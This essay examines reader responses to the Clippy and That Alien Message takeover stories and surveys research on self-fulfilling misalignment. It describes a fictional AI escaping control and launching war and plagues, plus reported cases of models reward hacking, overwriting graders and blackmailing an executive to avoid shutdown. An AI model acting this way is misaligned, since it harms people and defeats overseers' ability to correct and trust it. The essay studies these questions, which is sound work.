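Suppose a reader in 2022 gave each of the first three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and now regards all three as certain. That reader should multiply the probability of the whole chain by eight (2 × 2 × 2), so an estimate of one in a million becomes one in 125,000, and 5% becomes 40%. Two readers who started with those estimates are still far apart after learning the same thing from the events of July 2026, because they disagree about the later steps. Even an eightfold increase is too large, since agents breaking out of a hacking test with their safeguards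 off doesn't make it certain that a system like HQU would break out of ordinary training.

### From software to factories

Readers in 2022 doubted the last step most. One could accept everything up to Clippy controlling the internet, but asked what it would do next, since making anything new requires factories and somebody has to build them. Another thought that people who work with software tend to underestimate how hard it is to get things done in the physical world, though he thought this difficulty would delay a takeover by only months or a few years.

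Branwen's story includes nanomachines. A few months after disputing the claim about the falling apple, titotal looked into a popular version of them, the "diamondoid bacteria" that Yudkowsky has used as an example. These would be tiny self-copying machines built atom by atom from diamond-like material. titotal found plenty of theory but very little laboratory work. Experimenters could move single atoms on a surface, but nobody had come close to building a machine that way.

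This counts against Yudkowsky's example more than Branwen's. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, Branwen rules out a single virus-sized machine that can take any molecule apart, on grounds of thermodynamics and chemistry. He instead imagines many kinds of simple machine working together, loosely modelled on living cells and on "xenobots", small clumps of frog cells that scientists have shaped to move about. Each machine carries a neural network with 10,000 parameters. At eight bits each, that is 80,000 bits, which DNA could store in 40,000 base pairs, not much more than a common cold virus of the adenovirus family carries. Storage is therefore no obstacle, but Branwen doesn't explain how the machine would read the parameters, calculate with them and act on the result while it ate and reproduced.

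A commenter said that robots were hard to manufacture and the internet was easy to shut down. Branwen replied that people keep missing the story's nuclear war and its plagues made with synthesized genomes. He supposed he would have to add a section on the tens of thousands of companies that will one day make genes and other biological products to order.

The current version has no such section, and it is understandable that readers might miss the plagues. It only mentions "COVID-ζ" and includes masks and quarantine in a long list of things people are supposed to do. The war is almost as hard to notice. The same list covers vulnerable nuclear arsenals and false alarms, and on the last page the "remaining" missiles launch, which implies that others were launched earlier. Branwen seems to have had a clearer picture of the catastrophe than he put into the story.

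The commenter accepted that Clippy could kill everyone, given the story's assumptions, but doubted that it could survive afterwards. He thought power plants would soon stop, and Clippy would have to run mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories with whatever robots existed before the war. It would spend the first months racing to keep every link of the supply chain intact, then years rebuilding an economy from rubble.

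Branwen answered that computers alone need far less electricity than computers and a whole civilization. He is right about the quantity, since a billion devices drawing 300 watts each would use 300 gigawatts, less than a tenth of what the world's power stations now produce on average. But someone would still have to repair the power lines and replace the devices. If 5% of the devices failed each year, Clippy would need 50 million new ones a year from factories that depend on thousands of suppliers. A nuclear war would make both repairs and manufacturing harder.

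He also pointed out that it is hard to cut a country off from the internet. Russia had spent about a decade preparing to disconnect itself and still couldn't do so fully, and Ukraine was flying drones through satellite connections. The commenter replied that Russia wasn't trying as hard as a world facing extinction would, and didn't control the cities where the data centres were. Both were arguing about whether people could stop Clippy, which is a separate question from whether Clippy could manage without them.

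The obvious fix is for Clippy to keep people alive and working until machines can replace them, roughly as Clymer's U3 does with its human recruits. Clippy could try this, since it can already bribe, blackmail and impersonate almost anyone. But it would have to run the world through human workers for years, risking discovery every day, and Branwen's Clippy is in too much of a hurry for that.

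## Experiments on models trained on stories about bad AI

The incidents of 2026 don't show how the AI systems involved learned to misbehave. In the Clippy story, HQU learns to misbehave from an old text about a villainous AI. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that real models similarly behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. If the hypothesis is true, publishing a story about an AI takeover may make a takeover slightly more likely.

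### What readers worried about in 2022

Some of Branwen's first readers noticed that the story could itself be such a text. One commenter on *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* thought the way HQU becomes Clippy was "very implausible", but was still a little nervous that web crawlers, which collect pages for search engines and training data, could reach the story. The commenter asked whether Branwen could block them and get the Internet Archive to remove its copies.

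Yitz, the reader who suggested filling the internet with stories about friendly AI, faced the objection that HQU copies only plans that promise a high reward. Yitz proposed giving the friendly AI in the stories an even larger reward than Clippy's, which would amount to a Pascal's mugging of HQU. Another reader doubted that HQU would find such a reward probable enough to matter. But HQU starts acting like Clippy on a probability of 0.001%, so it isn't clear why it would become sceptical here. Someone else asked why HQU didn't try being a safe AI first, since it could switch to Clippy's plan later.

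iceman, who wrote "Friendship is Optimal", posted a parody for future models to read. It repeats, in the tone of an encyclopedia, that an AI in training is more likely to be CelestAI, the AI from that story, than a paperclip maximizer. It gives web addresses for the story and the My Little Pony cartoons, with transcripts for any reader that can't process videos yet. By the end it is insisting, on the strength of a made-up interview from 2023, that ponies are better than humans. Another commenter rebutted this in the same style, with footnotes.

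At least one person read "Friendship is Optimal" because of the parody. The exchange also shows a weakness in Yitz's plan. Anyone can write text for future models, so people who disagree about what a good AI would do can each try to fill the internet with their own version.

### A part to play or a prize to win

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, hypothesized in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (March 2025) that training a model on blog posts warning that advanced AI will want the wrong things makes it more likely to want those things.

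When developers tell a model that it is an AI assistant, its idea of an AI assistant comes from its training text, and much of what people have written about AI is about killer robots or deceptive machines. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the resulting range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when it plays a particular role.

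Models can apply what they have learned about a role without being reminded of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on separate statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When told that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. This is a small, harmless version of HQU's inference that it is Clippy.

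Besides making the inference, HQU calculates that a successful takeover would bring a vast reward, and it copies Clippy for that reason. Self-fulfilling misalignment doesn't require this calculation, and the model needn't notice that it is playing a part. HQU would therefore ignore a story in which an AI betrays its makers and gains nothing by it, but a model that was only playing the expected part might copy it. Yitz's friendly stories should also work on such a model but not on HQU.

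Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He finds it suspicious that so much misbehaviour in real models matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the writing may have helped to cause the behaviour. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change what a model is trained on and see whether its behaviour changes.

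### Documents about a cheating Claude

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025) describes an experiment of this kind that Hu, Wright and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They had a model write two sets of documents about an imaginary Claude. In one set, Claude is driven to maximize its reward and often cheats to get it. In the other, Claude does what users want and never cheats. The documents discuss cheating but contain no examples for a model to copy. The team then trained several models further on about 150 million tokens of the first set or 92 million of the second.

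In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after training on the documents about honesty. In a separate model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Not every model followed this pattern. One of the larger models didn't cheat more after training on the documents about cheating, and the smallest didn't cheat less after training on those about honesty.

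The models' written reasoning also became more like HQU's. The largest model reasoned about how to get reward in 0.5% of cases at first, and in 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating. The figure was 2.2% after training on the documents about honesty, apparently because some of them explained that doing what users want is the best way to maximize reward. This is a bad sign for Yitz's idea of promising friendly AIs an enormous reward, since stories with this promise might mainly teach a model to think about reward.

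Later training removed most of the effect. In one test, models could see and overwrite the code that would grade their programs. After minimal further training, the Haiku model that had read about cheating tried to overwrite it in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary one. Realistic further training brought the rate down to zero or close to it, and left only weak traces of milder habits, such as flattering a user's political views. But later training can apparently hide an effect without removing it. In another trial, Hu and colleagues put models that showed very little interest in reward through a simple exercise that encouraged cheating. Those that had earlier read about a cheating Claude became much more interested in reward than the others.

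The documents might also have caused harm because they were false rather than because they were about cheating. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless answers that the models had reason to reject as false. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to other questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. Falsehood probably explains little of the Anthropic result, because the documents about an honest Claude were just as invented and mostly reduced cheating. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that a false fact did less damage when it was part of a coherent story, which the model came to believe, than when the model was simply instructed to assert it.

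### Half a million stories' worth of text

A reader of Turner's post suggested training a small model on Yudkowsky's writing, or on short stories about misaligned AI, to see whether it became more misaligned. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed, and that the more interesting test would be to scatter "doom text" through a model's ordinary training data.

Tice and colleagues have come closest to doing this. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. They left the text unchanged for one model and removed nearly everything about AI for another. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents included science-fiction passages and film plots,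 but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, based on a passage in the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The synthetic documents described AIs in situations similar to most of the dilemmas, but the team wrote no matching documents for about 1,500 others, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

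| Training text | Misaligned choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

The third row is weaker evidence that discourse about AI "causes" misalignment than the paper's title suggests. The model trained on the most text about bad AI picked the misaligned action about 50% of the time, which is no worse than choosing at random. On the other dilemmas, the extra documents made no difference. Good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to dilemmas that the documents didn't cover.

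The second row supports the hypothesis better, since removing the web's discussion of AI did reduce misaligned choices. But the filter blocked over 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI as well as villains such as HAL 9000, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the villains.

The team then gave all four models the same further training in safety and helpfulness. The model trained on good examples still made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, 9% compared with 34%, when both had instructions to be helpful and harmless. The model trained on bad examples was now also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of the main training, some of the harm lasted.

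The quantities are also far from anything one author could produce. The Clippy story takes less than half an hour to read, so it is perhaps 10,000 tokens long. That is about one part in 55 million of the text in this experiment, while the synthetic documents amounted to

5.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> / 10<sup>4</sup> = 550,000

stories of that length. A developer's training set today may contain many trillions of tokens, which makes a single story's share smaller still. Copies, summaries and arguments about the story add to that share, but not by a factor of half a million. Nobody knows whether a model's response depends on a text's share of the total or on the amount of such text, and Tice and colleagues list this among the questions they leave open.

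The researchers used small models and could afford to train each version only once. The models chose between two written options, which isn't the same as doing something harmful with real tools. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

Emergent misalignment looks a little like HQU, in the Clippy story, treating its own hacking as evidence that it is Clippy. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions. Ordinary alignment training made the model behave in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent. Training on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad removed the wider misbehaviour, so it seems to matter whether a model has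 learned to see cheating as a sign of bad character.

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, worries that the problem will get worse when models begin to think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written much darker things about superhuman AIs than about chatbots. Takeover stories would then be more relevant to a model's idea of itself.

### Blackmail and science fiction

The closest parallel to HQU's discovery in a commercial model involved research rather than fiction. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments, probably because its training data included published transcripts of those experiments. Anthropic had to take further steps to remove the persona.

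A much better-known case began with a 2025 test in which Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of the email system at an imaginary company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In some versions of the test, the model blackmailed him up to 96% of the time.

In May 2026, Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*). Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added "Maybe me too" (Thubron, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*).

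In a more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They think it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how an AI in such a story would behave, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hadn't covered work with tools. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training also tended to reduce the misbehaviour, which suggests the misbehaviour came from the original training text rather than from badly chosen rewards.

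This evidence makes it reasonable to suspect that Claude learned blackmail from science fiction. But Kutasov and colleagues don't report the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train a model without stories about evil AI and see whether it still blackmails people. Claude could instead have learned blackmail from the many accounts on the internet of people using a secret to save their jobs, and the name effect might only show that its safety training was attached to the name.

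A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejected the idea, arguing that AIs in novels resist being switched off for the same reason that real ones would, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if you still exist. On that view, removing the novels would change little. The instruction to think about long-term goals gives his explanation some support in this case. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* complained that Anthropic was blaming humanity for a fault the company was supposed to prevent.

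### Friendly stories, tried at last

Kutasov and colleagues' work gives better evidence that stories about well-behaved AIs reduce misbehaviour than that stories about bad AIs cause it. They generated stories of the first kind and trained models on them before training on the usual conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described an AI handling a difficult conversation, with a narrator explaining how it set boundaries or coped with self-criticism. Training on just 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. In a larger experiment, combining stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests of the constitution documents, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

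The researchers aren't sure which feature of the stories produces the effect. They got a better result, more efficiently, from three million tokens of conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them thoughtful advice. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The team warns that the score doesn't rule out bad behaviour in untested situations.

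For models like Claude, then, Yitz was closer to the truth than the reader who said that friendly stories would have no effect without a reward attached. That reader's objection may still hold for a system like HQU, whose training encouraged it to hack rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to do this if its training encourages it.

Outside the companies, Aaron Silverbook took up the same idea and asked for about $5,000 in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* to produce books about well-behaved AIs. His project produced five thousand AI-generated novels, many of which add a new character to a familiar plot. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, he gives the example of *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Tice and colleagues used some of the project's stories in their experiments.

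Silverbook's next set of stories was about a kind of loving angel and didn't involve AI. The angels were represented by a symbol with no previous associations, so that developers could train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of the angels. He wrote beforehand that he didn't really expect this to work. *Special Persona Training* reports "mildly positive" results from a first test on half a billion tokens.

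### Filters, labels and markers

The experiment with four models gives the best evidence on filtering as an alternative. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples without filtering cut them to 9%. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues think good examples worked better because they often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas the filtered data contained almost no such choices.

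There is a separate case for filtering out descriptions of how people catch misbehaving AIs. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that an AI trained without these descriptions would have to work out on its own how to get around security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could notice. This argument would apply much more to a detailed safety paper than to Branwen's story, in which nearly every safeguard fails because somebody isn't paying attention.

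Developers could also keep the stories but label them. In conditional pretraining, they mark some text as good and some as bad, so the model learns about both and can later stick to the good. Transformer says filtering has to catch roughly 90% of the bad examples to work, whereas a model trained with labels can learn to recognize bad stories that nobody has labelled. The article cites no test of the method on fiction about AI.

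Authors can do something similar themselves by adding a marker string, a long sequence of random characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search for the string and leave out every page that contains it. The marker doesn't inconvenience human readers, and it also works on any copy of the page that includes it. But it only works if developers check for it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on a page that contained it, so the marker can also help reveal when a developer didn't check.

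### Whether to keep the stories off the web

After the reward-hacking experiment, *Consider keeping your threat models private* warned readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that publishing descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make those outcomes more likely. A commenter on Turner's post thought that people who discuss misaligned AI have a responsibility to do what they can to keep the companies' crawlers off their pages. Another doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of other tokens.

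The doubter is probably right about a single story. If every alignment writer stopped publishing these stories, models would still learn about evil AI from a century of novels and films, but people would lose the warnings that try to be technically accurate, along with readers' corrections to them. The cryptography researcher could object to the flaw in Clippy's cryptocurrency, and other readers could argue about MuZero, because Branwen had put the story where strangers would find it. Blocking only the crawlers that gather training data would avoid most of this loss. The 2022 request also covered search engines and the Internet Archive, so it would have made the story harder for people to find and check.

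Developers are better placed than fiction writers to deal with the problem, because they can add millions of tokens of good examples to a model's training, which no writer can do. In the one experiment that tried both adding good examples and removing discussion of AI, the removal brought no clear further benefit.

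## What readers did with the details

People skim, give up halfway, or argue for days about one sentence, while a language model processes every token of its training text. Comments, votes and later links record some of what human readers did with the two stories, but leave out everyone who read without responding and nearly everyone outside the forum.

One reader of *That Alien Message* gave up about three-quarters of the way through, then saw a comment about the surprise ending, went back and liked it. Most people who abandon a story don't read the comments or leave one. The thread also has few visitors from other sites. One who came from "the dog AI safety youtuber", presumably Rational Animations, thought the people of Earth seemed slightly meaner in the text than in the film.

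### Points, votes and links

By 2025 the LessWrong post of the Clippy story had 407 points and 120 comments, tying it for thirteenth place among the site's posts from 2022. Votes from established members count for more, so the points probably came from far fewer than 407 people. The moderators also "curated" the post, meaning they recommended it to the whole site. In the curation notice, Ruby expressed hope that all stories like it would "remain fiction" and didn't discuss the technical claims.

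Each year LessWrong's members vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasted. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists the Clippy story tenth among 339 nominated posts, behind nine essays. Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" came fifth. It argues that training with rewards doesn't by itself produce a system that wants reward, whereas HQU wants little else. Either voters could value the story without accepting its account of HQU's motives, or different people voted for each post.

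Readers who liked a story weren't always alarmed by it. A commenter on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* passed on a review by David Pearce that read, "I love Clippy." Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning he puts preventing suffering above everything else.

According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, members published 5,330 posts that year, but only 333 people took part in the final vote. The 121 voters with at least 1,000 points cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes, or 56%. A high ranking therefore mainly reflects the opinions of the forum's regulars.

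*That Alien Message* is older, and links are a better guide to its use. More than 200 posts and comments link to it, the latest from May 2026. That total overstates its influence, because at least ten are in welcome threads for new members and others are in Yudkowsky's own posts. Judging by their titles, many of the rest are about keeping an AI in a box or a simulated world, and others are about learning from limited data or the difference in speed between people and machines. Readers seem to have used the story as a standard example in several different arguments.

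### Who is the AI?

Some readers of *That Alien Message* did not see at first that the humans stood for an AI. One spent half the story wondering what the lesson was and felt "completely caught off guard" at the end. Another recognized the subject only in the third-to-last paragraph. A newcomer who had started reading Yudkowsky on Bayesian reasoning a few days earlier asked, "Is the point that the Earth people are collectively the AI?" Someone later confirmed that it was.

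Readers who knew science fiction had a reason to miss it, because a reader who expects a story about first contact watches the aliens for surprises, not the humans. Two of these readers thought of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, which is also about people trying to decode a message from the stars. One said that halfway through he thought he was reading a synopsis of the novel.

Yudkowsky's placing of the moral caused more confusion. A commenter warned that many people would stop when they reached it, assume the story was over and think it "crummy" and incomplete. Another, bambi, had got to the end and still offered a choice of three lessons:

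- rationalists end up with paranoid delusions;
- an AI as clever as billions of people could be dangerous if its makers ignored it;
- people should breed for intelligence so that they can crush their creators.

bambi correctly guessed the second, but objected that the only reason to believe it was that "a sci-fi metaphor on a web site said so".

Readers who were surprised by the story also didn't always agree with its argument. One reader, who admitted to missing the point until about halfway, called the story and the previous day's essay the most convincing things Yudkowsky had written on the subject. Another already agreed with him about boxing and said the story made the point clearer. bambi still thought the whole line of argument was "lunacy". Only the first reader reported being persuaded, and that reader had already read a lot of Yudkowsky's work on AI.

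### An IQ of 140 and a vial in the mail

One person stopped reading at the first sentence of Yudkowsky's story, which gives the average IQ as 140. He objected that this is impossible because the average is 100 by definition. The number is only illustrative, and others pointed out that Yudkowsky had written "on our scale", but the thread still digressed at length into Richard Feynman's school IQ test, whether average scores were still rising, and how many people in a group can be above average.

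Phillip Huggan focused on the vials that the alien dupe mixes. He suggested X-raying the mail for beakers, controlling the jelly used to grow bacteria as strictly as plutonium, and inspecting new proteins with neutron bombs nearby. Someone replied that controlling the jelly would end 99% of bacteriological research. Huggan also wanted computers that would destroy themselves at the first anomaly. A commenter with more software experience asked whether he would trust his life to a computer not crashing because his child had downloaded something.

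Another reader gave a better answer, saying that blocking protein machines protects against AI about as well as banning box cutters from aircraft protects against terrorism in general. The vials were only the first route Yudkowsky had thought of. Huggan had found a weakness in that route, but a cleverer planner would presumably choose another. Still, his approach wasn't foolish, because he was asking why specific defences would fail, and replying that an AI "would think of something" doesn't answer that.

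### One sentence about an apple

The sentence about the falling apple is part of Yudkowsky's essay rather than the plot, and readers took it literally from the start. A commenter named Pearson asked for a proof of concept, suggesting that a program that searches for short explanations be shown a bent blade of grass or three frames of a falling ball to see what it produced. He did not expect anything like modern physics. He said that if an AI he built did suggest general relativity, he would stop working on it until somebody had solved the problem of making it friendly.

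Yudkowsky replied, "You askin' for some extra experimental evidence?" He said that any AI that could pass the test would either be friendly already or mean that humans were "dead flesh walking". Pearson answered that he hadn't meant a full AI. He wanted to see how much a limited version of Solomonoff induction could do, and asked whether that counted as playing with dynamite too.

Pearson had the stronger argument. A small program's failure could have shown how much of the difficulty lay in the search, though it would not have refuted a claim about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's reply applies only to a system powerful enough to be dangerous, and Pearson's suggestion didn't require one.

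Later readers found a different fault with the test. If relativity is wrong in a way physicists haven't noticed, a very clever AI might propose a different theory, and its makers would conclude that it was harmless. One reader thought the makers would still recognize a theory that agreed with relativity wherever anyone had checked, while another expected an AI that clever to lie.

Other readers tried to work out for themselves what the machine could learn. When someone doubted that an AI could learn human psychology from a video of a falling rock, a reader called Marcello spent five minutes listing what it might learn instead, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, and the colours people see. Someone objected that he was assuming the machine already knew about planets, minerals and optics. Years later, an undergraduate extended the list as far as quantum mechanics and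 said they hadn't tried "that hard".

Yudkowsky had hoped fiction would get readers to apply their own ingenuity, and it did, but they applied it to a video of a rock rather than to the grids in the story.

In 2023, fifteen years after the story, titotal investigated the sentence in full, and the debate over the physics began again. titotal's post had 152 points, slightly more than the 144 for the post about Frost's film. The sentence probably lasted because it is short, names a theory and a number of frames, and is in the author's own voice. Anyone who knows some physics can argue about three frames of an apple, whereas nobody can check whether nine cloned geniuses would stay loyal for half a billion years.

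### Reassuring links or a "Gish gallop"

Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* gave readers many hyperlinks to check. One commenter was "overwhelmed by the number of hyperlinks", felt "mild existential terror", and was impressed that every link led to a clear example of feasibility. Another said the links made the story feel more grounded.

A reader called Jiro offered "Gish gallop" as a "less charitable description" of the links. The term comes from debates with creationists and means making more weak claims than an opponent could answer in the time available. habryka replied that the description was plausible, but asked whether any of the linked articles failed to support the story. Rob Bensinger was astonished that anybody could find the description plausible.

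Readers then argued mostly about the word "plausible". Bensinger had taken it to mean at least an even chance in this context, while habryka put Jiro's theory at about 1%. Half a dozen others said whether they thought "plausible" was stronger or weaker than "possible", and whether they were native speakers. One participant wrote an example of a useful comment, in which a sceptic opens the first three references and explains what is wrong with each.

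Three links is a small sample. If a fifth of all the links failed to support their claims, three chosen at random would all support theirs about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.51). A reader would have to check 14 to bring that chance below 5%. Finding three bad links out of three would be much more informative, because that would happen less than 1% of the time if only a fifth were bad.

LGS did check one link, the MuZero one, and disputed it, and also accused the story of gish-galloping. Branwen had first linked to the MuZero paper, then changed the link to his own page on the subject, which lists many papers. LGS complained that it was now unclear which paper was supposed to support the claim. This is a fair criticism of one link, but LGS had said that "many" of the links failed.

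The best defence of Branwen was that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments, whereas he gives a single argument with support for each step. This clears him of the charge but makes his links matter more, because a single argument fails if any essential step does. A critic of the story therefore only needs to find one bad link supporting a step that nothing else could replace.

Knowing the literature also helped less than one might expect. nostalgebraist had read many of the papers and still couldn't follow how HQU worked. The reader who began the long discussion of infinite rewards said he knew nothing about 95% of the technology in the story, but he found a problem in Clippy's motive without opening any of the papers, by following its reasoning.

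### One mistake and all the rest

The anonymous cryptography researcher who objected to Clippy's first theft was frustrated that whenever the story reached a field the critic knew, "the author shows his ignorance". The critic complained about the flaw in the cryptocurrency, the escape over scattered computers, and "Engrish", the word that makes MoogleBook's researcher think his reviewer is Chinese. The critic said the word properly describes the English of Japanese speakers, but Branwen cited dictionaries that also apply it to speakers of other Asian languages.

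The critic admitted that these were "trite details" but said they raised doubts about how much Branwen really knew. That is a reasonable way to judge an author when you can't check everything, since if Branwen is careless about cryptography, he may be careless about neural networks too. But this assumes he took equal care over both. An author may look up the step the plot depends on and improvise the jokes, so a mistake about "Engrish" is very weak evidence about HQU. The complaint about moving a huge model across slow connections is much more relevant.

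Branwen called the objections "spotchecks" and answered them one by one. He also addressed the critic by a first name, although the critic was posting anonymously. The critic, one of the people best qualified to check the story, accused him of exposing someone merely to score a rhetorical point and ended the conversation.

Some readers overlooked the nuclear war, and others missed different details or misread their tone. One reader couldn't tell whether the passage insisting that Clippy2 has no consciousness was mockery or Branwen's real opinion. Branwen said it was mockery with a serious point, which was that people working on AI safety can leave consciousness out of the discussion if a system can fold proteins and run fleets of drones without it.

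### The story without its links

Branwen wanted a delayed surprise, so he asked in the thread whether he should print the story twice, first with no links and then immediately again with all of them.

A commenter guessed that ten people would skim for every one who read both versions, but came round to the idea because it sounded fun. He proposed sending the two pages to different people and asking who had got more out of it, but the conversation turned to page layout.

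They considered a two-column layout and a button for showing the links. Branwen rejected the button because first-time readers almost never use a feature they have to switch on. His solution was "reader mode", which hides the links and most of the site's other apparatus until the reader moves the pointer over them. On the Clippy page it starts automatically and switches off when the reader scrolls to the end, making all the links appear at once.

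At least one person used it as Branwen intended. This reader had come to the story from an argument about AI elsewhere, was pleasantly surprised by the new mode, and praised the separate page that gathers all the links. Branwen replied with "sheds tears of joy". Another reader found the boxes that pop up over links so annoying that they avoided his site altogether. They learned from a reply that a setting turns the boxes off.

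Someone who stops halfway in reader mode may never find out that the story has sources. For those who finish, the surprise of finding a paper behind a strange phrase shows only that the phrase isn't invented. To know whether the paper supports what happens in the plot, they have to open it, as LGS did.

### Five sentences for a busy reader

One commenter who had no time to read the full story asked for a summary, saying that fiction is especially hard to skim. PoignardAzur, who doubted that Clippy could survive after winning, replied with a five-sentence summary.

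| In Branwen's story | In the summary |
|---|---|
| A search over designs, large batches and an abrupt general solution | A system "becomes sentient due to a stroke of luck" |
| A 0.001% chance of being Clippy, outweighed by an enormous reward | It suspects that it might be Clippy and decides that it would benefit |
| Stolen cryptocurrency, rented computers and flaws in software | Flaws in software and "progressively more powerful hardware" |
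| Fake posts and conspiracy theories to occupy people | Social media as a distraction |
| Averaged graphs, the compute threshold and LevAIthan | Nothing |
| Nuclear war, plagues and nanomachines | Nanomachines |

PoignardAzur keeps the order of events and the odd idea that an AI could come to think it was Clippy, but leaves out the safeguards, the reasons they fail, and any suggestion that Branwen limited himself to known methods. PoignardAzur also omits the war and the plagues, which Branwen had pointed out to them elsewhere in the thread. The summary adds only the word "sentient", which brings in an idea Branwen wanted to keep out of such discussions.

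The summary was a favour to a stranger, not a test of memory, and its five sentences left little room for detail. Even so, it is general enough that it could almost describe a film about a robot uprising. The person who had asked for it found it "very helpful", and may now know the Clippy story only from this summary.

### Arguing from fiction

Readers of both stories accused one another of treating them as evidence. One reader of *That Alien Message* thought it showed very well how unsafe an arbitrary superintelligence would be. Another warned that it was fiction, that the difference in speed it described was "completely unrealistic", and that nobody should change their beliefs because of it. A third thought it was mainly useful for answering people who assume something can't be true because they can't imagine how it could be.

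The person who had given the warning agreed and often recommended the story, but would use it in an argument only with someone who assumed that a machine must think at human speed. The first reader then explained, "It was my beliefs that made me appreciate this story." If that is common, most of the enthusiastic comments come from people who were already persuaded before they read the story.

In the thread under *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Yitz suggested filling the internet with friendly stories. Davidmanheim replied, "Reasoning from fictional evidence, I see," and said Branwen's point was that approximately every objection to AI being dangerous fails, not that this particular failure was likely. Yitz answered that he had only proposed a countermeasure that would work if the story's premises were true.

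Yitz's position was easy to defend, since anyone can ask what follows from a premise without believing it. Davidmanheim was right that the story is more useful for answering objections than for forecasting. But "approximately every objection" is far too strong, because Branwen chose which objections to raise and wrote the events that answer them.

A 2024 comment on Frost's film raised the subject again, describing reasoning from "a little bag of stories". How misleading such a collection is depends on who supplied the stories, and writers who fear a takeover mostly write ones in which the AI wins. One of Branwen's readers did ask for an equally detailed takeoff story in which the AI turns out friendly, even though it emerges from a great power's cyber-warfare programme and models itself on "Pootie the Russia maximizer".

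## Experiments on what stories do to readers' beliefs

A quick search found no experiment that measured people's beliefs after they read *That Alien Message* or the Clippy story, though one may exist. The evidence so far is indirect. Psychologists have run many experiments with other stories, and a few people have tested short texts about AI.

### Absorbed in a murder

Green and Brock (2000) studied narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story, in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They gave students "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl called Katie to death. Some students got it laid out like a newspaper report, others like a short story in a literary magazine. The students then answered questions about violence, psychiatric patients and whether the world is fair. They also rated 15 statements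 about their absorption, including ones about whether their minds had wandered and whether they had a vivid image of Katie.

In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did, by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). In the third, with 274 students, the gap was about 0.3. Labeling the story as fiction made almost no difference, and students who believed they were reading fiction were just as absorbed.

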